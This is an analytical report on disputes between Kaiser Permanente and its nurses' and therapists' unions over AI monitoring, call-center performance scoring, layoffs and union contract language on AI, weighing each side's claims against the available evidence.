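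One fall in one week is weak evidence, since patients with sitters fall too, and neither side seems to have published fall rates from the trial. It is also unclear how much of the monitoring uses AI. Benito describes a human technician doing the watching, though other nurses told The Markup that Kaiser had tested AI monitoring in the Bay Area. CNA says it stopped a pilot that would have replaced bedside sitters with cameras. Scott-Slovick was still complaining about cameras in September 2026, so the union may have stopped only one of several programs, or Kaiser may have started again.

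The nurses have difficulty finding out what technology Kaiser uses. Their contract requires Kaiser to notify the union about new technology, but CNA says Kaiser sometimes doesn't. The union has therefore asked members to report unfamiliar systems and is compiling its own list. Kaiser declined to give The Markup an inventory.

### The union's survey

National Nurses United's statistics on AI come from a survey it ran between January 18 and March 4, 2024. More than 2,300 registered nurses and union members nationwide responded. Several of the most striking results apply only to nurses whose employers use a particular kind of software.

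| Response | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Do not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI | All respondents | 60% |
| Employer uses software to score acuity | All respondents | Half |
| Own assessment does not match the acuity score | Nurses whose employers use such software | 69% |
| Computer generates hand-off reports for the next nurse with the help of AI | All respondents | About 12% |
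| Hand-off reports do not match their own assessment | Nurses whose employers use automated hand-offs | 48% |
| Cannot change software's assessments, such as pain scores | Nurses at facilities where devices capture images and sound | 29% |
| Cannot change scores that predict outcomes, complications or discharge | Nurses at facilities that use such scores | 40% |

Some news reports have dropped these qualifications. The Markup wrote that two-thirds of the surveyed nurses had disagreed with a computer's prediction, but the 69% figure covers only half the sample, so the share of all respondents is about 35%. Healthcare Brew applied the 40% figure to all respondents. The hand-off complaint comes from a much smaller group of about 130 people, or about 6% of the sample.

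The survey has other weaknesses. The union was already campaigning against AI when it questioned its own members, and nurses with a complaint were probably more likely to answer. The union announced the results without giving a response rate or explaining how it had recruited respondents. It also published no separate figures for Kaiser.

A mismatch between a nurse's assessment and the software's also doesn't show which was right. The survey answers about overriding software are more useful, because nurses know whether a system lets them change a score. Even if nurses and software were equally accurate, a hospital that blocked corrections would lose any information the nurse had and the software lacked. The survey gives a reason to ask how common such blocks are at Kaiser, though it can't establish the answer.

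### How Kaiser times its advice nurses

The most detailed complaint about technology comes from the call centers, where about 1,000 CNA members answer advice and triage calls. Seven current and former nurses described the work to The Markup for an investigation it published on July 9, 2026, as contract talks were beginning.

They said that managers routinely criticize nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call or summon them to performance meetings. They said call time also counts towards each nurse's monthly score. Other software tries to predict each day whether a nurse is being unproductive or failing to pick up calls quickly. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse in Vallejo since 2010 and a union steward, has accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers found that the nurse had done everything right except keep the call under 15 minutes. Sanchez had not seen anyone fired for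 long calls but feared that the pressure would push nurses to quit or retire early.

Many calls need more than 15 minutes. Nurses cited patients with several symptoms or a chronic illness, new parents who need reassurance, and people who have just had life-altering news. Calls through an interpreter often take half an hour or more. Sanchez once stayed on the line for over an hour with a suicidal man because the police had not yet reached him, knowing that the call could raise the average for weeks.

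If Kaiser does score nurses on average call time, a nurse who regularly serves patients with limited English could look slow every month, while a single long emergency call should do little harm to a monthly score. Suppose a nurse takes 300 calls a month with an average length of 12 minutes. Making one of those calls last 65 minutes would raise the average by only about 11 seconds. But if one call in five went through an interpreter and lasted 30 minutes, and the rest took 12, the average would be 15.6 minutes. The nurses also say that managers question individual long calls, which would add pressure that the average does not reflect.

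The nurses also said they have to follow a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice, so a nurse with more to say must leave something out or risk a performance meeting. Pa Vue, who has worked in call centers for most of the past decade, lost points for repeating advice to a patient whose unusual symptoms suggested a possible heart problem. Vue had also seen nurses score lower for going against the software's recommendation or booking an appointment without consulting a doctor.

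Another nurse, whom The Markup did not name, spoke to an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. The nurse first thought the woman was suicidal, then realized she was in shock and needed someone to talk to. The nurse wanted to comfort her but held back for fear of a lower score and a reprimand.

After a call like that, nurses used to have around ten minutes to finish their notes and collect themselves. They now typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy, but longer at quiet times or with a manager's permission. The nurses said this pace can make them miss signs of how a patient is doing.

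In the summer of 2024 Kaiser began testing AI software that rated the empathy and tone of voice of nurses and patients. Nurses signed a petition asking for patient privacy, more transparency and the right to use their professional judgment. One of them said the software "did not understand our job and would grade us wrong all the time". Debru Carthan, a Kaiser worker from another union who sits on a labor committee on AI, worried that the software could mark down nurses from different cultures. Kaiser ended the test in November 2024, but union representatives heard that managers might bring it back.

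Kaiser denies the central allegation. A spokesperson told The Markup that Kaiser does not judge call-center staff by average call length or hold them to call-time targets, and that people review and oversee any tools in its contact centers. Kaiser would not answer questions about the empathy test, including whether patients knew that software was rating them.

Kaiser's denial and the nurses' accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Managers could leave the average out of a nurse's score and still question individual long calls, or they could measure efficiency in some other way. The nurses' statement that call time counts towards the monthly score is harder to reconcile with Kaiser's. A score sheet could settle that point, but The Markup's article cites no score sheet, call log or written time limit, and its evidence on the 15-minute rule consists of interviews. Seven nurses are a small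 share of 1,000. At least three of them also represent colleagues in performance meetings, so they know directly how managers treat long calls, but they see the worst cases. Still, several people gave the same 15-minute limit under their own names while working under it, which makes some kind of time pressure likely.

There is no comparable evidence of harm to patients. CalMatters asked the state's health plan regulator in 2024 for complaints about call times at Kaiser, and the request turned up none. This counts somewhat against the nurses, but a patient can't complain about advice the nurse decided to leave out. The nurses also don't learn what happens to callers after the call, so they can't say whether anyone was harmed.

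The advice nurses' experience helps explain why CNA saw the therapists' dispute as partly its own. NUHW says Kaiser handed mental health triage to clerks with scripts. The advice nurses still do their own triage, but they say Kaiser times them and gives them scripts as if they were clerks. "You aren't calling Comcast," said Charlotte Capulong, who has worked in nurse call centers for 22 years, referring to the cable company. "We're dealing with life here."

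CNA has also taken the issue to the state legislature. In July 2026 lawmakers were considering a bill that would protect doctors and nurses from retaliation for overriding automated recommendations and require health care employers to give staff a yearly inventory of their automated systems. Another bill would bar employers from using AI to predict workers' emotional state, which might have covered the empathy test. Earlier bills that CNA endorsed did not become law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one in 2025, and another failed that year for the third year in a row, opposed by Kaiser and other companies.

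### The 2025 layoffs in San Rafael

The layoffs that CNA protested in 2025 were to eliminate 41 nursing positions at Kaiser's outpatient clinics in San Rafael and Petaluma, north of San Francisco. Kaiser told the union in June that it planned to cut 42 registered nurses and nurse practitioners, and bargaining saved one position. The cuts were to take effect on October 14 in 14 departments, according to KQED's *Kaiser to Lay Off Dozens of Outpatient Nurses in San Rafael* (2025). These included prenatal care and dermatology, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser plans nurse layoffs* also lists adult primary care, pediatrics, general surgery and mental health.

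The cut affected 41 nurses, less than 0.2% of CNA's nearly 25,000 members at Kaiser but a large share of those at the clinics. Kaiser said it affected 18% of outpatient nurses in San Rafael, while CNA estimated closer to 23%. The two sides apparently counted different groups, since 41 is 18% of about 228 nurses and 23% of about 178.

Kaiser said that outpatient care in San Rafael had grown during the pandemic and had since moved to other settings or locations. It pointed to 400 open nursing positions in the region and offered to help the affected nurses move into hospital jobs. Kaiser does not seem to have published how many took those jobs, so the number of nurses who left the company could be well below 41.

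The nurses disputed Kaiser's claim that demand had fallen. Lisa Maldonado, a labor representative for CNA, said the surge in patients came after the pandemic, when people who had put off care for years came in sicker. In Local News Matters' *Absolutely unacceptable nurses rally against layoffs at Kaiser Permanente San Rafael* (2025), Maldonado said Kaiser was ten months behind on colonoscopies yet wanted to cut nine gastroenterology nurses. A backlog that long would make Kaiser's explanation hard to accept for that department, unless the shortage was of doctors or procedure rooms. CNA also argued that Kaiser, which made nearly $13 billion in 2024, could afford to keep the nurses.

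Neither side attributed the layoffs to AI. In National Nurses United's *Kaiser San Rafael nurses to protest clinic layoffs* (2025), Hunter Mills, a nurse in the special needs department, blamed a plan to save money by moving patients to telehealth. Telehealth visits take place by phone or video instead of in person, but a clinician still has to conduct them. The idea that AI caused these layoffs probably comes from the September pickets, where the union protested against both.

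In separate cuts that autumn, Kaiser eliminated more than 200 positions across 15 hospitals and clinics, mostly in information technology and food services, as KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente Lays Off Employees Across California Ahead Of Mass Strike* (2025) reported.

### Injuries, violence and workload

There is very little evidence that nurses raised their own safety on the March picket lines. Reports from that day quote them on AI and on solidarity with the therapists, but not on injuries, assaults by patients or workload. WSWS called for safe staffing ratios in its report from the pickets but quoted only a therapist. Some of the thousands of nurses who might have been there surely talked about these issues, but CNA did not include them in its public case for the strike.

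A different union's strike may have caused some confusion. Members of the United Nurses Associations of California/Union of Health Care Professionals did cite workplace safety, along with staffing and wages, when they walked out in January 2026. Piedmont Exedra's *Nurses hit picket line at Bay Area Kaiser hospitals* (2026) described them picketing at the Oakland Medical Center, where CNA's nurses picketed less than two months later. CNA had addressed workplace safety in its 2022 contract, according to Kaiser Permanente's *KP and CNA Reach Tentative Agreement that Honors Our Nurses*, and that contract was still in force in March.

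CNA usually uses "safety" to mean patient safety, and its main safety demand is more staff. California limits the number of patients per nurse, for example to four in an emergency room. Benito called staffing "a constant fight" in Vallejo, where nurses often have to argue for more staff than Kaiser proposes for a shift. In 2023 a man died in the Vallejo emergency waiting room after eight hours without treatment, as nurses complained that the department was short-staffed. Kaiser says it meets or exceeds the state's staffing rules.

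Short staffing also makes the job harder on nurses. Pam Cronin, a pediatric nurse in San Rafael, told KQED before the layoffs that "the work doesn't go away just because the nurses go away". But the best account of harm to nurses comes from the call centers, where nurses described feeling harassed by the monitoring and getting half a minute to recover from a call with a suicidal patient. Their complaint is in substance about their own health and safety, though CNA has presented it mainly as a threat to patients.

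### The pickets of September 2025 and September 2026

CNA held informational pickets at 22 Kaiser facilities on September 23, 2025, and at the same 22 on September 1, 2026. Most of the pickets lasted about two hours. One of the facilities was in Los Angeles, outside the area of the March strike. The union's demands changed between the two dates.

| | September 23, 2025 | September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
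| Contract | In force, no talks | Early stage of talks on a new one |
| Jobs and staffing | Opposition to recent layoffs; safe staffing | Safe staffing on every unit and shift |
| Pay | "Wage theft" | Not a main demand |
| AI | Opposition to untested technology | Contract protections and a say in how Kaiser tests and introduces AI |

National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses across California to hold informational pickets protesting layoffs, wage theft* lists AI as one complaint among several. In it, Michelle Gutierrez Vo, the CNA president, said that technology like AI cannot replace nurses, but she did not ask for a specific rule on it. *Kaiser Permanente nurses hit picket line to protest recent layoffs and AI* (Gomez, 2025) reports that Eric Newsom, an intensive care nurse in Los Angeles, was more open to AI and wanted it to give nurses more time with patients. Nurses in Vallejo also worried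 about their pensions, which Kaiser had not proposed to cut.

Gomez also reported that the union believed untested technologies were leading to wage theft. The wage dispute involved payroll software, not AI. CNA said Kaiser had underpaid nurses since at least 2021, after changing its payroll system. An arbitrator later ruled that Kaiser must pay more than 1,000 nurses, KQED's *Kaiser Permanente to Pay Owed Wages to More Than 1,000 Nurses* (2026) reported in October. The union estimates the total at tens of millions of dollars. Kaiser rejected the union's description of the dispute but said it would comply with the ruling.

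By September 2026, staffing and AI were the two main issues, according to Vinasco's *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns* (2026) and KALW's *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and AI*. In National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses to hold informational pickets at 22 California hospitals*, San Francisco nurse Deb Capistrano gave the union's position that new technology must be tested and regulated, and that Kaiser must include nurses in discussions about introducing it. With a new contract to negotiate, CNA could now ask for enforceable terms that addressed its objections. Kaiser replied that the existing contract already includes the principle that technology supports nurses and does not replace their judgment.

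The nurses' demand for a say could mean a right to comment on a tool before its launch or a much stronger right to block it. Kaiser already has to give notice of new technology, so the union presumably wants more than that. Nurses involved in testing could also ask for the fall rates and call data that are missing from the public argument. CNA declined to describe its specific AI proposals to The Markup before the talks, and its picket announcement does not make clear how much control it wants.

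## Kaiser's case

Kaiser set out its position mainly in messages to the striking therapists, which it also posted online. Two days before the strike, it told them that AI "does not replace human assessment" and makes no decisions about care. It asked them to judge its intentions by its hiring, saying it had increased the number of licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25% over five years and doubled its mental health workforce over ten. It also said it had never eliminated mental health clinicians' jobs in the region through layoffs.

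### The hiring record

Kaiser's best argument is the shortage of therapists. Kaiser Permanente wrote in April that the supply of clinicians had not kept up with demand, despite its efforts to bring people into the field. More than 400 trainees enroll in its mental health programs each year, and another program helps clinicians afford the steps to a license. Kaiser has patients waiting and legal deadlines for seeing them, so it can use every hour that software saves. KQED's *Is AI Coming for Your Therapist's Job?* reported that Kaiser hopes AI note-taking will let clinicians see more patients in a day. Therapists may well dislike the extra work, but that plan would not eliminate their jobs.

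The hiring record is weaker evidence about the future. If both growth figures cover the same group of employees, the workforce grew by about 60% in the first half of the decade and 25% in the second. Most of the growth would then have come before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation about a patient's troubles. For much of that time, regulators were also pressing Kaiser to shorten patients' waits, which gave it reason to hire regardless of its views on AI.

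Kaiser gave percentages without headcounts, so an outsider can't verify the growth from its messages. The claim about layoffs is easier to test because NUHW would know of any, and it does not appear to have named one. But Kaiser could move therapists out of triage, as NUHW says it did, or leave vacancies unfilled, and still truthfully say it had never had a reduction in force.

### The layoff clause and "flexibility"

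Kaiser answered that its contracts had contained layoff language for decades. That is persuasive for the old language, and anyone with the earlier contracts can check it. Layoff clauses are common in union contracts and often protect employees, for example by requiring notice or severance pay, so having one is no evidence that an employer plans to use it.

But the union also objected to new proposals. KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* reported NUHW's claim that Kaiser wanted to make layoffs easier. Kaiser said the union was making assumptions about two of its proposals, on new technology and on its "Model of Care". Kaiser's messages did not include the text of either, so people outside the talks can't tell whether the proposals would have weakened the old protections.

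Kaiser uses the term "Model of Care" for how it combines its own clinicians with outside providers. It argued that patients differ in how much individual therapy they need, and that fixed rules about schedules and outside referrals stop it from matching patients with available providers. It said several of its clinical programs already work without a required ratio of new to returning patients and have had good results, but it gave no data.

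Kaiser made a similar argument about technology. Laws, science and patients' expectations change, it wrote, so accepting contract language that limits its ability to adapt would be unwise. The new contract was to last about four years, and AI can change a lot in that time. The therapists had settled their previous contract in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and neither side could have written sensible rules for chatbots then.

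### Whether a written promise would cost Kaiser anything

The union replied that Kaiser should put its assurances in the contract. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the Oakland social worker, told KQED that Kaiser's negotiators denied any intention of replacing therapists. When the union asked them to put that in writing, she said, they answered that they couldn't predict the future and needed flexibility.

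The refusal suggests that Kaiser saw some value in keeping the option, but not that it planned to use it. Kaiser could truthfully say in 2026 that it had no plan to replace therapists and still want to be free to make one in 2028. Its denials were about its present intentions, while the therapists were negotiating terms for the next four years.

Kaiser's best reason to refuse is that "replace" is hard to define, and an arbitrator might have to define it. A scribe replaces some of a therapist's writing, and a questionnaire replaces some of the questions in an intake interview. Kaiser would say that both tools assist clinicians, but NUHW could file a grievance over either. The union already maintained that operators and an algorithm had taken over triage from licensed staff, so the promise might have given it a contract claim against a system Kaiser was already running. The promise could also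 outlast the contract, because US labor law generally keeps most terms of an expired contract in force while the two sides negotiate a new one.

These drawbacks are real, but narrower wording would have reduced them. Kaiser could have promised not to lay off any therapist because of AI and still been free to introduce new tools and keep its triage system. It had accepted the union's broader wording in Southern California in 2025, and it says its contract with CNA already contains a similar principle. Kaiser does not seem to have explained publicly why the northern therapists should be treated differently, though the triage dispute there is one possible reason.

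### The committee Kaiser offered instead

In June, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told the therapists that it had proposed a committee of managers, clinicians and union representatives to advise on AI in mental health care. NUHW rejected the idea, and Kaiser complained that the union had not discussed its substance first. In August, Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) described the offer as still open and similar to Kaiser's agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions. The Alliance represents 62,000 workers, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*.

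A committee might have given the therapists earlier warning of new tools and a chance to raise problems with them. But as Kaiser described it, the committee could only advise, so Kaiser could have introduced a therapy chatbot over its objections. The offer gave the therapists the voice they wanted but not the job protection they had asked for.

Kaiser used pay to press for a settlement. Its 17.5% raise would start only when members ratified a new contract, with no back pay for the time since the old contract expired. In *An update on contract negotiations* (2026), Kaiser Permanente accused the union's leaders of stalling because they would not agree to mediation dates before August. Kaiser later said a full-time therapist with a master's degree and seven years' experience could have earned up to $5,900 more if the union had accepted its earlier proposals.

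Kaiser also said that the same therapist could be earning about $36,000 more a year by October 2028. That figure includes step increases, the scheduled raises that the contract already provided. The four new raises of 5%, 4.5%, 4% and 4% compound to about 18.7%. On their own, they would add $36,000 a year only for someone who already earned about $193,000.

### What Kaiser told the nurses

Kaiser does not appear to have published any message to CNA or its members about the March 18 strike. It replied only briefly, through the press. It had said more about the sympathy strikes planned for December 2018, when it was "disappointed" with CNA and Local 39 because it had reached what it called generous contracts with both earlier that year.

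Once contract talks began in July 2026, Kaiser wrote to the nurses directly. Kaiser Permanente's *Negotiations underway on a new agreement* (2026) listed the subjects of the first five sessions, which included health and safety, travel nurses and "enhanced ratios" but not AI. CNA may not have raised AI yet, or Kaiser may have left it out, but nurses were picketing over it a month later.

Kaiser Permanente responded to those pickets on September 1 with figures on pay and retention. It said a typical "staff nurse II" in Northern California earned more than $100 an hour before overtime, or over $208,000 a year for full-time work.

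| Area | Typical pay compared with the market | Nurses who stay each year |
|---|---|---|
| Northern California | About 7% higher | 95% |
| Fresno and Sacramento | About 15% higher | No separate figure |
| Los Angeles Medical Center | About 21% higher | 93% |

The hourly rate is easy to check against the pay scales in the contract. Readers have to trust Kaiser on the market comparison, since it didn't say which employers it used. Pay was not one of CNA's main demands in September, so these figures do little to address the pickets' complaints. High retention is more relevant because nurses would presumably leave if conditions were as bad as some of them say, though good pay can also keep people in jobs they dislike. High retention offers limited protection against automation, because if 5% of nurses leave each year and Kaiser doesn't replace them, its nursing staff would shrink by almost a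 fifth in four years without layoffs.

Kaiser said it meets and often exceeds the state's nurse-to-patient ratios and adjusts staffing on each shift to patients' needs. State inspectors can check the ratios, but these are minimums, and California hospitals must add nurses when patients are sicker. A unit could therefore meet its ratio and still have too few nurses for its patients. Detecting such a shortage depends partly on the software that scores how much care each patient needs.

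CNA's nurses may have done less to develop that system than Kaiser says. According to Kaiser Permanente's *KP-CNA Bargaining Update #15*, from an earlier round of talks, Kaiser told the union it would replace a 1980s system with a product called Epic Acuity. It then proposed contract language to let nurses join discussions of the rollout and training. Kaiser seems to have chosen the software itself, though nurses may have helped adapt it afterwards.

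Kaiser says its contract language already protects nurses' judgment where AI is used, and it offered to share that language, so this is one of its easier claims to check.

### How Kaiser says it tests AI

Kaiser Permanente has published seven principles for using AI. Yang (2025), writing as Kaiser's vice president for AI and emerging technologies, gave the fullest version in *AI in health care*. Kaiser also has a one-page version for its workforce, in which the principles' initials spell PROTECT.

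| Principle | What Kaiser says it does |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Monitors and safeguards the data that AI tools use |
| Reliability | Keeps assessing tools as technology and care change |
| Outcomes | Rejects tools that don't advance high-quality, affordable care |
| Transparency | Tells patients and asks for consent "whenever appropriate"; explains tools to the employees who use them |
| Equity | Builds tools to minimize bias |
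| Customer focus | Puts the needs of members, doctors and employees who will use a tool first |
| Trust | Monitors tools continuously and invests in research on their effects |

Kaiser's transparency principle promises explanations to employees who use AI. But the empathy software tested in 2024 rated the advice nurses, so the principle does not clearly entitle them to an explanation.

Yang wrote that Kaiser adopts a tool only after assessing its quality, safety, reliability and equity, citing the AI scribe Abridge as an example. Before making Abridge widely available, Kaiser collected feedback from thousands of doctors and checked that it worked for patients who don't speak English. Kaiser published its method in a peer-reviewed journal. Clinicians must get each patient's consent and must review and edit the draft note.

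However, testing by doctors may not settle the therapists' worries about scribes. Therapists fear that patients will hold back when recorded, and even an accurate draft note could then leave out something important that the patient chose not to say. Marcucci-Morris told KQED that she wouldn't want a recording of her own trauma or family disagreements.

Kaiser Permanente (2026) made the broader claim in a March policy brief that every AI tool it deploys goes through "a rigorous vetting process". Nobody outside Kaiser can test that without knowing which tools it uses. A spokesperson told The Markup that Kaiser keeps specific information about its internal systems private "for security and operational reasons". Security is a good reason to withhold technical details, but less clearly a reason to withhold the tools' names, since Kaiser already advertises several of them.

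Kaiser's best-documented example of keeping people in charge is its hospital early-warning system, Advance Alert. The software flags patients whose risk passes a threshold, and a remote team of specialized nurses then reviews each case and works with bedside staff on the care plan. Kaiser's policy page *Artificial intelligence* cites this arrangement to support the claim that "AI never makes medical decisions". The claim is fair for patients the software flags, because nurses decide what happens next. For other patients, the software in effect decides that the remote team won't review them, though bedside nurses still can.

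Yang also called for large clinical trials and a national network of laboratories to test health care AI independently. CNA wants proof that a tool works before anyone uses it on patients, so the two sides partly agree despite the strike. They disagree about whether Kaiser's own tests are good enough until independent ones exist.

### The undisclosed technology behind the questionnaire

Kaiser's assurances about its e-visit questionnaire are the hardest to check. In a complaint to the state on July 20, 2026, NUHW (2026) alleged that the tool amounts to practicing psychology and social work without authorization. In response, Kaiser told KQED that every screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person, and that its clerical staff are trained to pass emergencies to clinicians. Any member can check the first claim by opening the app.

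Kaiser denies that the e-visit uses AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, but the denial is narrow. It would still be true if a simple scoring rule sent a patient to a class instead of a therapist, provided that Kaiser doesn't count the referral as a clinical decision, as NUHW does. CalMatters reported that the union also reads state law as barring any software, AI or not, from replacing a licensed professional's judgment.

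Kaiser's statement that a health professional reviews the answers within four hours may not settle the matter either. It comes from a Kaiser Permanente Division of Research article about e-visits in general, which the article said suited "straightforward health complaints". The mental health version could work differently. Both sides could also be partly right, if a patient gets an automatic recommendation at once and a professional reviews the answers later. Records of when each patient received a recommendation and when a professional opened the answers would resolve this. The Department of Managed Health Care is investigating but keeps the details of open cases confidential.

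Kaiser executives could have explained the tool at a San Francisco Board of Supervisors hearing the day after NUHW filed its complaint, but they declined to attend. The city and other local public employers had paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums the year before. Supervisor Rafael Mandelman took the executives' absence as a sign that the workers' account was accurate. That inference is weak, because a company facing a new complaint and about to enter mediation has other reasons to avoid public questioning.

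Kaiser said in its written statement that it had invested more than $2 billion since 2020 in expanding its mental health facilities and provider networks, and that it now consistently meets the state's rules on timely care. No one could verify the $2 billion figure without a breakdown. The claim about timely care is easier to test because California collects data on appointment waits from health plans, but short waits wouldn't show whether the questionnaire had sent patients to the right kind of care.

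## What other health-care contracts say about AI

Some of Kaiser's unions take a third position on AI, which is that workers gain more from a formal role in choosing and introducing it than from opposing it from outside. These unions belong to the Labor Management Partnership, an agreement under which they and Kaiser have jointly settled workplace questions since 1997. CNA and NUHW do not belong to it. The partner unions have bargained in two groups since 2018. One group, the Alliance of Health Care Unions, negotiated the AI agreement that Kaiser later presented to the therapists as a model. Half of the Alliance's workers are in the United Nurses Associations of California/Union of Health Care Professionals (UNAC/UHCP).

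### The case for partnership

*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026), an MIT case study, sets out the argument for this approach. The researchers sat in on a group of 17 union and 17 management representatives that met six times between May and August 2025 and spent more than 150 hours on AI. The group used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs and why, then both look for terms that suit them.

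Much of the argument is about when staff are consulted. An employer that shows staff a new tool just before launch has already decided what problem to solve, chosen a product and paid for it. The union can then do little except accept the tool or fight it. Staff who take part earlier can warn that it will add work or miss the real problem. Union members in the group described cases where Kaiser had bought tools before asking workers about them, or had asked and then left their suggestions out. Some of the frontline stories surprised the managers present, which suggests Kaiser was making decisions without information its staff could have given it.

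Outside a partnership, a union has few ways to get involved this early. US law requires employers to bargain over "mandatory" subjects such as pay and working conditions, which can include a new tool's effects on jobs. Unions have much less say over which problems an employer tries to solve with software or which product it buys. Employers may refuse to discuss "permissive" subjects like these, but Kaiser and its partner unions have often negotiated over them.

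They also have a precedent in Kaiser's introduction of electronic medical records, when union members trained as "peer advisors" helped their colleagues learn the system. Workers could cooperate without much fear for their jobs because the Labor Management Partnership's 1999 *Employment and Income Security Agreement* provides retraining and new positions for people displaced by technology. The agreement has no expiration date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections*. SEIU-UHW, a partner union outside the Alliance, tells its members that Kaiser must negotiate alternatives to layoffs for at least 60 days, then protect the affected workers' jobs and income for at least a year while both sides look for comparable positions.

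The 1999 pact helps explain why partnership suited the Alliance. Kochan and colleagues report that the AI group said little about job security because existing terms covered it. Judging by Kaiser's public description, its offer to NUHW included the advisory part of this bargain but not the job protection.

The MIT study describes how the two sides reached an agreement, but it came too early to show whether the agreement has improved anything. The researchers are also sympathetic observers. Kochan has studied the partnership since it began, and before the talks he presented both sides with a framework for involving workers, which the group later used. Kaiser and the Alliance could comment on a draft before publication. That makes the study's unflattering details more believable. Few of the managers in the group chose technology for Kaiser, and some told the researchers privately that they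 saw little value in some of the existing joint efforts.

### Why NUHW turned down a committee

In a fact sheet for San Francisco's supervisors, NUHW (2026) called Kaiser's proposed AI committee "powerless". It said Kaiser could veto the union's appointees and ignore the committee's recommendations. Kaiser had described the committee as advisory but did not mention a veto.

Critics of partnership can also point to the Alliance's recent history. Kaiser and the Alliance agreed on their AI text on August 22, 2025. By the end of December, Kaiser had stopped bargaining with UNAC/UHCP, accusing the union's executive director of making threats, which the union denied. In January, UNAC/UHCP complained in its *Bargaining Updates* (2026) that Kaiser was treating public criticism of patient care as a violation of the partnership. A union that risks this accusation whenever it speaks out may be giving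 up some of its freedom to campaign in exchange for its committee seats.

Partner unions also depend on Kaiser for money. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), written for Alliance unions in Oregon and Hawaii, describes contributions of $11 million a year to a trust for all the Alliance unions. The unions may spend this money only on partnership work. But neither the money nor the partnership kept UNAC/UHCP from striking and publishing its criticisms.

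Staying off a committee also has drawbacks. NUHW says Kaiser did not answer its requests for information about triage, and a committee that met regularly might have gotten some answers. A union can also ask for both a committee and a binding promise on jobs, and the Alliance unions have some version of both. NUHW's objection is therefore more convincing as a criticism of what Kaiser left out of its offer than as an argument against committees.

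### What the Alliance agreement requires

*AI and Technology* (2025), the text agreed by Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, opens with principles. AI "shall" complement the judgment of clinicians and other skilled workers, with "human evaluation" and the ability for people to step in "as appropriate". Kaiser will take employees' input during a tool's "lifecycle", which "may include" every stage from identifying a problem to evaluating the result.

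Two programs put these principles into practice. A national task force of five union and five management members will share information about planned tools, discuss them and recommend training. It covers projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. The other program asks for suggestions on using AI from Kaiser's more than 3,500 unit-based teams, in which workers and managers from one department meet regularly. Neither the task force nor the teams can stop a tool. Kaiser and the unions were supposed to set up the task force within 120 days of ratification, or by mid-July 2026 for UNAC/UHCP. In July, Kochan and colleagues still listed its launch as a next step.

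The negotiators knew that firmer wording would have consequences. The unions wanted Kaiser to involve workers from "inception", when it first defines a problem. One manager objected that such a promise would be hard to define and could lead to grievances, and the final text omits the word. The two sides also argued over the right to "override" AI recommendations. Managers replied that the law already makes licensed clinicians responsible for their own decisions, but this didn't help the unlicensed workers whom Alliance unions also represent. The two sides settled on the milder "complement" and added "professional practice" to cover those workers.

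The unions also asked repeatedly for a list of the AI tools Kaiser uses. Managers said that compiling one might not be feasible, which the researchers attributed partly to different parts of Kaiser buying their own technology. That is hard to reconcile with Kaiser's claim that it rigorously vets every AI tool it deploys, since vetting should leave records that could be used to make a list. However, few information technology staff took part in the talks, so the managers present may not have known what records existed.

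The unions promised their members more than the agreement's text supports. The Alliance of Health Care Unions' *Highlights of the 2026 Alliance-KP Agreement* (2026) describes a joint commitment that AI will "support—not replace—workers". The agreement contains no such commitment. It refers to the 1999 pact, which helps displaced workers but assumes that Kaiser may displace them. Kochan and colleagues concluded that the opening principles do not establish "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails". In August 2026, Kaiser Permanente quoted the same study to the therapists, including its praise for a "landmark agreement" but not this conclusion.

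Under one firmer duty in the agreement, Kaiser "will inform the union, per local practice" of new AI that monitors productivity or performance, and a union can pursue a violation under its local contract. If this clause had covered CNA's advice nurses in 2024, their union would probably have been entitled to notice of the software that rated their empathy, but Kaiser could still have used it.

### Whether the Alliance unions can enforce it

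The Alliance unions may be able to take the rest of the AI text to an arbitrator, depending on which document contains it. In March 2026, Kaiser and the Alliance unions split up their old National Agreement, moving pay, benefits and other mandatory subjects into local contracts and partnership matters into a new Partnership Addendum.

The AI language probably went into the Partnership Addendum, which is attached to the national partnership agreement. OFNHP, an Oregon union in the Alliance, negotiated the deal and told its members that the language would go there and that the structure was the same for every Alliance union (OFNHP, 2026). Its account fits Kaiser's written proposal. Kochan and colleagues write instead that the AI agreement became an addendum to each local contract.

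OFNHP explained that terms in a local contract are stronger because the union can file a grievance when Kaiser violates them. The Addendum offers less protection. Kaiser's proposal bars arbitration of national disputes filed after the old National Agreement expired. The bar may apply only to disputes from the months between contracts, but read literally it would also cover later ones.

The Addendum may also be short-lived. Its initial term runs until December 31, 2026, while the two sides discuss the future of the partnership. If they can't agree on a new term, it will last as long as the 2018 partnership agreement it is attached to. An employer can generally drop permissive terms once they expire, but not most terms on pay and benefits.

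### UNAC/UHCP's "critical AI protections"

UNAC/UHCP announced on March 20, 2026, that its members had ratified their Kaiser contracts. Before the vote, the union had told them that the deal included "Critical AI Protections" to ensure that AI does not come at the expense of skilled professionals. On AI, the union's slides on the national terms, *2025 Kaiser Bargaining National Tentative Agreements* (2026), list only a voice for workers, the joint task force, support for clinical judgment and a commitment to ethical use. All of these come from the Alliance agreement.

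UNAC/UHCP may have won stronger AI wording in its local contracts, but it keeps them on a members-only site. The union announced better seniority rights in layoffs and recalls. These would affect which nurses lost their jobs if Kaiser automated part of their work, but would not stop Kaiser from automating it.

### The Southern California sentence

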